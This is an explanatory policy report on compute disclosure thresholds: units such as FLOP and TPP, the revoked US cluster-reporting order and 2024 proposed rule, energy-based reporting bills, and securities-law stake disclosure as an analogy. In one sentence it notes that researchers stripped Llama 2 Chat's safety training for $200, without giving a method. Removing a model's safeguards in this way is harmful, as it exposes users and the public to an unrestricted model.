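# Disclosure thresholds for accumulating computing resources in AI development

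## What is accumulated computing power, and why require its disclosure?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) run their models on very large numbers of specialised chips. They buy some of these chips, rent others from cloud providers (companies that hire out computing power over a network) and reserve more by contract before they are installed. People in the field call this computing power "compute". A disclosure threshold for compute is a rule that requires a company to report, usually to a government, once the amount of compute passes a stated level. The United States and the European Union have both written thresholds for AI compute, though President Trump revoked the US order on taking office. Those thresholds apply to single training runs and single large machines, not to the total compute a company has accumulated.

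An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of the work in an AI model. Many AI chips are graphics processing units, originally designed for computer graphics. Engineers link thousands of chips over a fast network into a cluster that can work on a single task, and house clusters in data centres, which are industrial buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. A large data centre can cost several billion dollars, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the general case for governing AI through its hardware.

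Developers use clusters for training, in which a model learns from data, and for inference, in which the model answers users. Each answer takes little compute, but a popular model gives a great many. Sastry and colleagues cite older estimates from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and Amazon's cloud business that inference makes up 80 to 90% of the computing work. By those estimates, a rule that covers only training misses most of the chips' use.

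### Capacity and work done

The word "compute" covers two quantities that people often mix up. Capacity is a rate: how many operations a set of chips can do each second (FLOP per second). Work done is a total: how many operations the chips did over a whole job (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, has a useful comparison with a car, in which the operations spent on training correspond to the distance travelled. Capacity is then the top speed. One formula connects the two:

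work = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the chips reach in practice. It is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

The usual benchmark for the peak rate is the H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Nvidia's specification sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations. (The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number; shorter numbers are less precise and quicker to process.) Both figures assume sparsity, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page. Sparsity lets a chip skip multiplications by zero. Without it, the rates fall by half, to about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 990 trillion 16-bit operations, or roughly 10^15.

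Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who owns the world's AI chips, converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak 8-bit rates without sparsity. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch AI estimates the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. That hardware needs over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, which dates Epoch AI's estimate to January 2026. Epoch AI counts chips when they are delivered, which can be weeks or months before they are running in a data centre.

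US export law has a unit of its own, total processing performance (TPP). The definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule that restricts sales of advanced chips to China and a number of other countries:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, for the calculation D = A × B + C. The industry counts that calculation as two operations, one multiplication and one addition, which is why the formula includes a 2. TPP is therefore trillions of operations per second times the bit length. For the H100, that is 990 × 16 or 1,980 × 8, about 15,800 either way. The Bureau uses the highest value where a chip supports several bit lengths, and it ignores sparsity. Nvidia's headline figures assume sparsity, so using them would give about 31,700, twice the correct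 value. The 2023 rule covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance is high enough for their area. IFP, a US think tank, puts the H100 at almost ten times the threshold, which fits the figure of 1,600.

The choice of unit matters when a law sets a numerical threshold. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or 50,000 at 8-bit. The number of chips needed to reach a threshold stated only in "operations per second" can therefore differ by a factor of two depending on the precision assumed, whereas 100,000 H100s come to about 1.6 billion TPP at either precision. That many H100s draw up to 70 megawatts, at a maximum of 700 watts each, and the whole site would draw about 140 megawatts by Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a facility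 uses roughly twice as much power as its chips.

Suppose such a cluster trains one model at 35% utilisation. Its chips would do 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26, the US order's threshold for a training run, in about 33 days. The 35% is an assumption, and at the 30% that Sastry and colleagues use in a cost estimate, the run would take 39 days. Training time is inversely proportional to cluster size, so 10,000 H100s at 35% utilisation could do the same work in eleven months.

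### Three things that could trigger a report

A training threshold applies to a model, and the developer crosses it when the operations used in training exceed a set number, which was 10^26 in the US order and is 10^25 in the EU's AI Act. Applying the threshold requires a convention for which operations to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from broad data, while the EU also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, would exclude fine-tuning because customers repeat it many times on the same model and each round could trigger a new report.

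A cluster threshold applies to computing hardware. The US order required owners to report any cluster in a single data centre with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and links faster than 100 gigabits per second, even if they had not trained anything on it.

A holding threshold applies to a company's total computing capacity across all its sites, whatever the company uses it for. Neither the US order nor the EU's training threshold works this way. The US order called for disclosure of each cluster's computing power separately.

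For example, a company could have ten separate data centres, each with a cluster of 40,000 H100s. No site would reach 10^20 operations per second, even at 8 bits, so the cluster threshold would not apply. One site could still train a model using 10^26 operations in about 83 days at 35% utilisation, and a training threshold would then cover the run. But if the company used all ten sites to serve a chatbot, only a holding threshold would require it to disclose its 400,000 chips.

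### Disclosure, licensing and caps

A disclosure rule lets a company decide how much computing power to accumulate, as long as it reports it. A licensing rule requires the company to get permission first. A cap sets a limit that the company may not exceed, even if it reports or applies for permission.

Export controls, which are a licensing system, already rely on adding up capacity. The regulations, in CustomsMobile's copy of August 2026, require applicants for AI chip licences to state the total TPP of each export item, chip by chip. They also include a procedure for countries with a TPP allocation, which is a cap within the licensing system. Sastry and colleagues discuss a more physical cap, in which manufacturers would limit the links between chips so that nobody could join them into a very large cluster. They class reporting under "visibility" and this cap under "enforcement", and they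 disagree among themselves about which of these measures, if any, would be desirable.

Disclosure is the mildest of the three, but the other two partly depend on it. Sastry and colleagues point out that if a law requires safety measures for large training runs, a court can punish a violation only if somebody knows it happened. Heim likewise treats a threshold as a first filter, a low-effort way to decide which models deserve a closer look.

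### What disclosure is for

One purpose of disclosure is early warning of large training runs. Heim argues that developers know the size of a run in advance, because they can calculate it from the model's design and the amount of data, and have good reason to when the run costs millions of dollars. A training threshold can therefore trigger a notice before training starts. That matters because some precautions, such as security against theft of the model, have to be in place during training, and because a model may be dangerous even if only its developer's own staff use it. A cluster threshold gives an earlier but vaguer warning, since the company has to build the site first and the site's existence does not reveal what the company plans to train there.

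Governments may also want to know who could build a dangerous system, even if no one has decided to. The cluster threshold fits this purpose best. Sastry and colleagues observe that officials could use a cluster's specifications to tell whether it could train a system of a given size and to forecast which companies will matter in coming years. Public information already gives a rough idea, since facilities this large are hard to hide, but Sastry and colleagues judge it too coarse on its own. A training threshold would provide this information later, because a company appears in the records only once it plans a training run.

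Concentrated power is a separate concern, and it calls for a holding threshold. A company could control a very large amount of AI capacity, spread over many sites and mostly used for inference, without ever operating a record-breaking cluster. The argument for concern is that wider deployment takes more compute and tends to bring more influence. Sastry and colleagues say that compute records could help detect who has the largest inference capacity, but they caution that inference compute is less closely linked to impact than training compute is to capability. Their main concern about power is governments that gain control over computing. Their paper therefore gives the least support to the purpose that most needs a holding threshold.

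Disclosure rules meant to support export controls and international agreements need more than one trigger. Sastry and colleagues describe an international chip registry in which manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of AI chips, so that auditors could notice when chips were diverted. Such a registry would count holdings, and TPP would be the natural unit because export law already uses it. An agreement to limit the size of training runs would instead need training figures, with cluster reports as a check on them, because a cluster's size limits how much computation it can do in a given time. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can do about 8.6 × 10^25 16-bit operations in ten days at full utilisation, so a government that declared one could not secretly finish a 10^26-operation run on it in that time.

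### Why chips, and how far the argument goes

The case for disclosure depends on chips being easier to track than the other things that go into AI. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why they are. Large clusters are detectable because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning their holders can keep others from using them. They are quantifiable because one can count them and look up their speed. Finally, few companies make them. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced types of chips, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them.

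Data and algorithms are harder to control than compute because anyone can copy them at almost no cost once they are published. The US government's failed attempt to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s shows how hard it is to withdraw an idea once it is public. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, and rate data and algorithms "low" on detectability. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but it is hard to dispute that a machine hall is easier to detect than a file. Excludability matters mainly for licences and caps, and a disclosure rule can work without it.

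A reporting rule also need not affect ordinary users. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. They also estimate that 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million from a cloud provider. That figure is conservative, because the assumptions they use to price 2 × 10^25 operations, the estimated amount used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, give about $520 million for 10^26. The price falls as chips improve, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover smaller companies.

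Advocates acknowledge that disclosure has limits. Knowing where chips are and who owns them does not reveal what they are used for, and cloud providers rent most of theirs to others. Some dangerous models may also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, and researchers with $200 and a single chip stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat. A threshold high enough to exempt small users would miss both cases. Reports would also be valuable to spies and competitors, so a badly protected register could itself cause harm.

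Progress in algorithms is the more basic difficulty. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations would match one that needed 1.6 × 10^27 three years earlier. Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable models will still take the most compute, so thresholds will continue to identify the leaders even as older capabilities spread. They recommend reviewing the thresholds at least once a year. Heim is less sure that a threshold should fall in step with algorithmic progress, since society may get better at coping with a given level of capability.

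Sastry and colleagues also expect developers to get better at splitting one training run across several data centres, though in 2024 they thought training on large numbers of scattered chips was not yet feasible. Better splitting would most weaken a cluster threshold, especially one that counts only chips inside a single data centre. A count of a developer's total holdings would not depend on where the chips were.

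## What have governments asked companies to report about computing capacity?

The US government has tried once to require companies to report that they are acquiring large computing clusters. President Biden ordered it in October 2023, the Commerce Department proposed rules less than a year later, and President Trump revoked the order before the rules took effect. Other reporting requirements related to AI hardware depend on how much electricity a building can draw or whether a company develops advanced models. These reports give governments some information about where the chips are, but very little about who controls them.

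### The order and its cluster clause

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties (Federal Register, 2023). The first applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. The second required any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report this, along with the cluster's location and total computing power. This duty also covered owners that did not develop AI, such as a bank with a large enough cluster.

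The order left the Secretary to define "large-scale" and, until then, applied the threshold of 10^20 operations per second described earlier. The machines also had to be "transitively connected" by links faster than 100 gigabits per second, which means that machines A and C count as connected if each has a fast link to machine B, even without a direct link.

On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The survey would not have reached companies that owned large clusters but built no models. The Bureau then drafted a permanent rule that would have required both groups to report regularly.

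### How the proposed rule defined a cluster

The proposed rule appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024. It would have covered clusters with networking above 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity". Tripling the networking threshold from 100 gigabits per second would have excluded clusters with slower links, which are less useful for training a single large model.

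The Bureau also settled two questions about counting that the order had left open. It counted one multiplication and one addition as two operations, and it excluded sparsity. If sparsity were included, about 25,000 H100s would reach 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits, half the number given earlier. The Bureau did not specify the bit length, so the count could still differ by a factor of two between 8 and 16 bits. The words "for AI training" may imply 16 bits, then the usual precision for training.

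The Bureau's proposal also dropped, without explanation, the order's requirement that machines be "physically co-located in a single datacenter". Suppose the company from the earlier example, with ten sites of 40,000 H100s each, had joined two of them with fast enough links. The pair would have had about 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits, and under the proposal the Bureau could have treated them as one cluster. Under the order, neither site would have counted. The company might have replied that a link between two cities is not "data center networking", which the proposal still required. Without fast links between its sites, the company would have had nothing to report under either version, since neither added up a company's total holdings.

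### Who had to report, and when a company "acquires" a cluster

The proposed duty applied to any "covered U.S. person", meaning US citizens, permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and entities organised under US law, including their foreign branches. The Bureau added that "company" could include universities and research centres. A US company would have had to report a cluster run by its branch in another country. But the definition does not mention subsidiaries, and a subsidiary incorporated abroad is a separate legal entity, so a US parent could perhaps have avoided reporting a cluster by having a foreign subsidiary buy it.

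The trigger for reporting was "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, and the Bureau defined none of these terms. On an ordinary reading, they cover buying a cluster, building one, or receiving one in another way, such as through a merger. It is less clear whether they cover renting. A customer who reserves a whole cluster for three years gets most of the practical benefit of owning it, but the machines stay in the provider's building and the provider's staff maintain them.

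In its press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security described the proposed rule as a requirement for "the world's leading AI developers and cloud providers". This suggests that providers would have reported hardware and developers would have reported any training run above 10^26 operations. If so, a developer that rented a very large cluster and used it only to serve customers would have had nothing to report.

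The proposed text also replaced the order's "possess", which describes a continuing state, with "coming into possession of", which describes an event. Read literally, it would have required a company to report a cluster when it planned or made the acquisition, then file a short statement in each later quarter saying that it had no new activity. After seven such statements in a row, or 21 months, the company could have stopped filing while still running the cluster.

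However, the Bureau wrote in its introduction to the rule that companies would keep filing for as long as they met the reporting requirements, with a simple notice if nothing had changed. Three trade associations raised the issue. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the largest US business lobby, asked whether a company had to go on reporting a cluster it had already reported. SIIA (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association, asked the same about clusters in continuous use. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) recommended letting companies simply confirm that a reported cluster was still in operation. Such confirmation is important for a government that wants an up-to-date record of holdings, because it distinguishes companies that still have their clusters from those that have sold them.

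### The quarterly timetable

Companies would have emailed notifications on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. Each would have had to list activities planned for the next six months. A purchase planned well in advance for September would have appeared in both the April and July notifications, so officials could have seen whether the plan had changed.

After receiving the notification, the Bureau would have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to respond to any request for clarification, with the option of asking for more time. The Bureau set itself no deadline for sending the questions.

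The proposal listed four topics the questions had to cover: training activities, ownership and security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the results of safety tests, and other matters of safety or national security. None of them is about clusters, although the order had called for the location and computing power of each cluster. The list was a minimum, so the Bureau could have added questions. But the owner of a cluster that had never been used to train a model would still have faced mandatory topics written for model developers.

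The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a California nonprofit that works on the dangers of very capable AI, asked for a fifth topic on the "location, capabilities, usage, and security" of clusters. It suggested questions about the type and number of chips, the links between them, planned expansions with dates, electricity contracts, recent sales of hardware and the buyers, and the split between training and inference. The answers would have come close to a register of computing capacity, though they would still have described one cluster at a time.

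MIRI supported the quarterly schedule but noticed a gap. A company that decided on April 16 to start an unplanned training run would not have had to report it until July 15. The 33-day run in the earlier example could have finished weeks before then. MIRI proposed that companies report such decisions promptly, for example within one business week. It also wanted reports to become more frequent if training runs became shorter.

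### The legal basis

The Bureau had no AI statute to rely on, so it used the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the President require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. Executive Order 13603 had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to the Bureau.

The Bureau therefore had to connect AI clusters to defence. It argued in the Federal Register that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software increasingly depend on AI, so the government must know whether US companies can supply good and secure models. That includes knowing how many companies have "the computing hardware necessary to develop" such models. This is a reasonable argument for counting potential developers, but less obviously one for counting the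 chips a company uses to run a chatbot. A rule meant to reveal concentrated economic power would probably need its own statute. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) backed the proposal and urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly.

The reports would also stay confidential, because the Defense Production Act forbids publishing them unless the President decides that withholding the information is contrary to the national defence.

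### What the comments objected to

The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 large technology companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about 83 hours per quarterly report. This is the minimum per company, although the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called it the maximum. Split among five companies, the same total would be 1,000 hours each.

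The Chamber, CCIA and SIIA argued that the Bureau's estimate of the hours required was far too low. They cited their members' experience, but none offered an alternative figure, so it is hard to know how far off the Bureau was. The Chamber said companies would need to bring together the people who run the infrastructure, build and test the models, forecast customers' demand for compute, and handle legal matters. Forecasts of customer demand would matter mostly to cloud providers, so some of the Chamber's members evidently expected to report capacity they planned to rent out.

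CCIA and SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber wanted them once a year. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer questions. None of them suggested extending the six-month look-ahead to match. With yearly reports and a six-month look-ahead, the government would have had no advance notice of anything planned for the second half of each year. Two reports a year would have covered the whole year, but without any overlap to show when plans had changed. SIIA's worry that the reports might burden start-ups is less persuasive, since a start-up with 50,000 H100s would have spent far more on hardware than on reporting.

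Neither these three associations nor MIRI disputed the thresholds of 10^20 operations per second and 300 gigabits per second. But CCIA and SIIA asked for a consistent way of counting compute and pointed to principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Those principles concern the compute used to train a model, so they would not have settled which bit length to use for a cluster.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy think tank, objected to compute thresholds altogether. It argued that a model trained with a lot of compute may be harmless while a smaller and better one may be dangerous, and it recommended thresholds based on performance. The argument has some force for models but does not apply to clusters, because a cluster that has not yet trained anything has no model for officials to test.

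Few comments addressed the distinction between owners and renters of computing capacity. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, Chaudhry (2024) pointed out that developers often do not own or directly control the chips they train on. He proposed a registry in which chip-makers would report large sales and the identity of the buyers, data-centre companies would report the type and number of their chips, and developers would report which hardware they had used. Companies with large clusters would also report when they sold a significant number of chips. Officials could then compare the reports to find, for example, chips that a manufacturer had sold but no data centre had reported.

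Chaudhry wanted the registry to use the order's original definition of a cluster, which specified 100 gigabits per second and a single data centre. His version would have included clusters with slower links but excluded a cluster split between two buildings.

MIRI wanted providers to hand over know-your-customer data, which identifies customers, for clients who buy significant amounts of compute. This included clients below the reporting threshold, because a client that stays just under it may be trying to avoid reporting. The trade associations did not discuss whether the owner or the renter of the compute should report, though some of their members may well have been both owners and renters.

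### The revocation

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148. Some accounts instead name Executive Order 14179, an order on AI that he signed three days later. But the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) includes a letter in which Trump told the Speaker of the House that Executive Order 14148 had revoked Biden's order, which is one of the 78 executive actions it lists.

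The revocation removed the instruction to the Commerce Department but did not by itself withdraw the proposed rule. Trump told two senior advisers to review all agency actions taken under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024, two months before the change of government. The Bureau never made the rule binding, and it is unclear whether it formally withdrew the draft or simply dropped it.

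Trump's list of revoked orders does not include Executive Order 13603, which delegated the information-gathering power, so a later administration could try again to require reporting without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force. Its successor could cancel the new requirement just as easily.

### Counting megawatts instead of chips

Electricity is the other common trigger. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report every year on their operations, including energy use, water use and waste heat. In the US, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, H.R. 9183, would require operators of AI sites above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impacts each year to the Environmental Protection Agency, which would publish everything except confidential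 commercial information. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes the bill, which Representative Don Beyer introduced on June 8, 2026. It covers any facility, or connected group of facilities, that houses equipment for AI training, inference or deployment.

H.R. 9183 is stricter than its predecessor, a 2024 Senate bill that would have set up a voluntary system with no power threshold and no penalties. Under H.R. 9183, an operator whose report was more than six months late could be fined based on the size of the site and the length of the delay, though the bill does not specify an amount. A draft U.S. Senate amendment would set a lower threshold and have operators report energy and water use to the state for each data centre with a peak demand of 25 megawatts or more.

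The table converts these power thresholds roughly into numbers of chips. It assumes 1.4 kilowatts per H100 for a whole site, the figure behind the earlier estimate of 140 megawatts for 100,000 chips. The EU threshold covers only the computing equipment, so its conversion uses the chip's own 700 watts. Servers contain other parts that also draw power, so the true number of chips is lower.

| Measure | Trigger | Who reports | Smallest site or cluster covered, in H100s |
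|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^20 operations per second in one data centre | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | 25,000 to 100,000, depending on the counting method |
| Proposed rule of 2024 (never binding) | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity | US persons and companies | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| H.R. 9183 (pending) | More than 50 megawatts | Operator of the site | About 36,000 |
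| Draft Senate amendment | 25 megawatts or more | Operator of the site | About 18,000 |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Owner or operator of the data centre | At most about 700 |

A power threshold can therefore cover much smaller sites than the US cluster threshold did. It is also easy to check, since the grid company has its own record of the connection. However, the computing capacity that a megawatt can power grows as chips become more efficient. If a new generation of chips does twice as much work per watt, a 50-megawatt site can double its capacity while its operator reports the same electricity use. A cluster of 10^20 operations per second needs about 140 megawatts with H100s, counting 16-bit operations, but will fall under the 50-megawatt threshold once chips are about 2.8 times as efficient.

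An outsider who knows the chip model can use an energy report to work out roughly the smallest number of chips a site could hold. For example, if an operator reported that a site full of H100s used 400 gigawatt-hours in a year, its average power use would be about 46 megawatts, enough to run about 33,000 H100s at full power. Idle chips use much less electricity than busy ones, so a half-used site could hold considerably more. Without knowing the chip model, nobody could reliably estimate computing power from the energy figure.

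The reports would show even less about who controls the computing capacity. A large data centre may involve a property company that owns the building, a cloud provider that owns the chips, and an AI developer that rents them for several years. The operator files the environmental report, and H.R. 9183, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, would not require operators to name their customers. If a developer rented 60 megawatts in each of ten buildings from ten different operators, it would be using about 430,000 H100s, but its name might not appear in any of the ten reports the government received.

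New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the most advanced AI models, requires their developers to register with the state. Officials can use the register to identify which companies to ask about model safety, but it does not list how many chips each company has. A cloud provider that trains no advanced models of its own has no reason to register, however many chips it owns. To find out who controls the computing power in New York, an official would have to match the register to energy reports and private cloud contracts, and no public authority routinely sees those contracts.

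### The position in December 2026

Outside export controls, no federal rule in the US requires a company to report that it has acquired a large cluster or how much compute it holds in total. H.R. 9183 is still a bill, and FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *HR 9183* (2026) lists its referral to House committees on June 8 as the last action. Senator Ed Markey's companion bill has four cosponsors, all Democrats. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless they pass first. Their sponsors could reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will control the House.

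Data centres in the EU still file yearly energy reports. The EU's AI Act also attaches duties to models that pass a training threshold, as does California's law on advanced AI. New York's registration requirement began in November 2026, and the rest of the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The requirement's future may depend on Congress, because the sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act want to prevent a patchwork of state rules on advanced AI.

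## How does securities law handle the gradual build-up of a stake?

The compute rules described so far apply to one cluster, one building or one model at a time, whereas securities law adds up an investor's holdings in a company. In the United States, anyone who can vote or sell more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must report it publicly, usually within days. The total includes shares spread across different accounts and shares the investor has only bought the right to acquire. Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 imposes this duty, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, writes the detailed rules and receives the reports.

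### Why Congress wanted early notice

Congress added section 13(d) through the Williams Act of 1968. In the 1960s, companies increasingly faced cash tender offers, in which a bidder offers shareholders a fixed price for their shares for a limited time. A bidder that paid with its own shares had to register them and publish information about itself, but one that paid cash had to reveal almost nothing. A cash bidder could also first buy a large block quietly on the stock exchange, from shareholders who did not know that someone was trying to take over the company.

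A House report on the bill argued that people seeking control of a company have plans that could change its share price if other investors knew about them. The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023), the release that last revised the reporting rules, quotes this passage. It also quotes Manuel Cohen, the SEC's chairman in 1967, who told senators that the law must not favour either managers or those who wanted to replace them. Williams thought takeover bids were often a useful check on bad managers.

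The Williams Act originally set the threshold at 10%, and Congress cut it to 5% in 1970. In a large company with thousands of small shareholders, a holder with well under 10% can sway a contested vote. A percentage threshold is easy to apply to shares because each company publishes how many it has, but nobody publishes an official total for AI chips.

### What the holder has to reveal

The full report, Schedule 13D, requires holders to disclose their "identity and intentions" as well as the size of their stake (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *SEC Adopts Final Rules to Amend Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules*, 2023). They must state where the money came from, including loans, and whether they plan a merger, a sale of major assets or a change in the board. They must also list their recent trades and any contracts concerning the shares. They have two business days to amend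 the report after any important change, and a change of 1% in the stake always counts as important.

Most large shareholders have no such plans. Index funds and pension funds often pass 5% simply because they manage so much money, so the SEC lets them file a shorter form, Schedule 13G. They must certify that they are not trying to change or influence control of the company. The SEC sets different deadlines for different holders:

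| Holder | Form | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Investor seeking influence over control, or otherwise unable to use the short form | 13D | Five business days after passing 5% |
| Passive investor with less than 20% | 13G | Five business days after passing 5% |
| Bank, fund manager, insurer or similar institution with no aim of control | 13G | 45 days after the end of the quarter; five business days after the end of the month if above 10% |
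| Investor who passed 5% without a purchase that section 13(d) covers | 13G | 45 days after the end of the quarter |

A fund manager that passes 5% in early January can therefore wait until mid-May to report. Before 2024 the 45 days ran from the end of the calendar year, so the same manager could have waited more than 13 months. The last row includes investors who buy no more than 2% of a company in any 12 months. They still have to report, but on the slower timetable and with less detail.

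Eligibility for the short form depends on the holder's purpose, which can change. A passive investor that decides to seek influence must file a 13D within five business days, and may not vote its shares in the company or buy more until a cooling-off period has passed.

The SEC can punish an investor for a late report without showing that the investor meant to break the rule. One court held an investor liable even though his lawyer had misinformed him about the duty to report. A wilful violation can be a crime.

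### Which shares count

The threshold applies to "beneficial ownership", which means the power to vote or sell shares, whoever the company's records list as the owner. *Reporting of Fund Positions*, a legal guide to fund reporting, explains that the power to direct someone else's vote or sale also counts. A fund manager can therefore be the beneficial owner of shares that belong to its clients. Rule 13d-3, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires holders to add up all the shares of the same class that they beneficially own, whatever form the ownership takes.

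The rule also counts shares the investor does not yet have, if the investor has the right to acquire them within 60 days. The Code of Federal Regulations (2007) lists options and warrants among these rights. An option is a right to buy at an agreed price, and a warrant is an option that the company itself issues, usually on new shares. The calculation is:

percentage = (shares held + shares obtainable within 60 days) ÷ (existing shares + new shares the holder could obtain within 60 days)

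Suppose a company has 100 million shares, and a fund holds four million of them plus a warrant for two million new ones. If the fund can use the warrant in 50 days, its stake is 6 ÷ 102, or 5.9%, and it must report. If it has to wait 90 days, its stake is 4% and it doesn't have to report. The two million new shares are added to the total only when calculating this fund's stake, so nobody else's percentage changes.

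Investors could easily avoid a 60-day limit by writing contracts that take effect on day 61. The rule therefore drops the limit for investors who acquire the right to influence control, so an option they can't use for three years counts immediately.

A recent AI industry case closely fits the 60-day rule. On July 20, 2026, Nvidia reported a 9.3% stake in Nebius, a cloud company that rents out AI chips. According to Investing.com's *Nvidia discloses 9.3% stake in neocloud computing firm Nebius* (2026), the stake was about 22.26 million shares, including shares Nvidia could buy under a warrant from a $2 billion investment announced earlier in the year. Nvidia could not use the warrant before September 11. Sixty days before that is July 13, and the fifth business day after July 13 is July 20. The dates suggest that the warrant took Nvidia over 5% on July 13, long after the deal was public but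 two months before Nvidia could use the warrant. The report covered Nvidia's stake in a company that owns chips, but not any right Nvidia might have to use them.

### Investors who act together

Three funds could each buy 4% of a company and agree to vote together. Section 13(d)(3) treats such a group as a single person if its members act together to acquire, hold or dispose of the shares. The group would hold 12% and have to report, although no member holds more than 5% alone. The agreement can be informal, which makes it hard to prove.

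A broad definition of a group could discourage shareholders from talking to each other for ordinary reasons. In 2022 the SEC proposed to rewrite parts of the group rule and add exemptions. In 2023 it dropped most of this and issued guidance on the existing standard instead. Under that guidance, shareholders who merely exchange views do not form a group, but an investor that tells others about its coming report so that they will buy before it is filed may well form one with them.

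There is some evidence of such tips. EDGAR, the SEC's public database of company filings, used to publish logs of the internet addresses that downloaded documents. In *Shining a Light in a Dark Corner*, Flugum, Lee and Souther used these logs to identify institutions that seemed to know in advance about campaigns by activists, who are investors that buy a stake to press for changes. Institutional Investor's *Investors Seem to Know About Activist Campaigns Before They Happen* reports that certain institutions downloaded documents about several of the same activist's targets in the ten days before the activist reported its stake. An activist gains from tipping other funds because they buy shares cheaply and are likely to support it in a vote. The downloads are only indirect evidence, because an institution that had studied an activist's habits might guess its next target without a tip.

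### The gap that cash-settled swaps opened

The power to vote or sell is a good test of influence when investors hold shares or rights to shares. But banks also sell contracts that pay out as if the investor owned the shares. In a cash-settled total return swap, the fund receives no shares or votes. The bank pays the fund any rise in the share price plus dividends, and the fund pays the bank any fall plus interest. If a fund has a swap on one million shares and the price rises from $50 to $60, the bank owes it $10 million for the rise. British investors more often use a similar contract called a contract for difference.

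The bank does not want to bet against the fund, so it usually buys one million shares to cover itself. When the swap ends, it has to sell this large block quickly, and the fund is an obvious buyer. Until then, the bank has little reason to care how it votes the shares, other than to keep its client happy.

In 2008 Schaeffler, a family-owned German maker of bearings, used swaps in its bid for Continental, a much bigger producer of tyres and car parts. German law required a report at 3% for shares and, separately, at 5% for rights to receive shares. Schaeffler held 2.97% in shares and rights to another 4.95%. It also had cash-settled swaps on about 28%, which did not count toward either threshold. When it announced its bid that July, it had exposure to about 36% of Continental without having reported any of it. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, investigated and found no breach of the disclosure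 rules. Continental's board accepted an improved offer in August. Since 2012, German law has required investors to report cash-settled positions as well.

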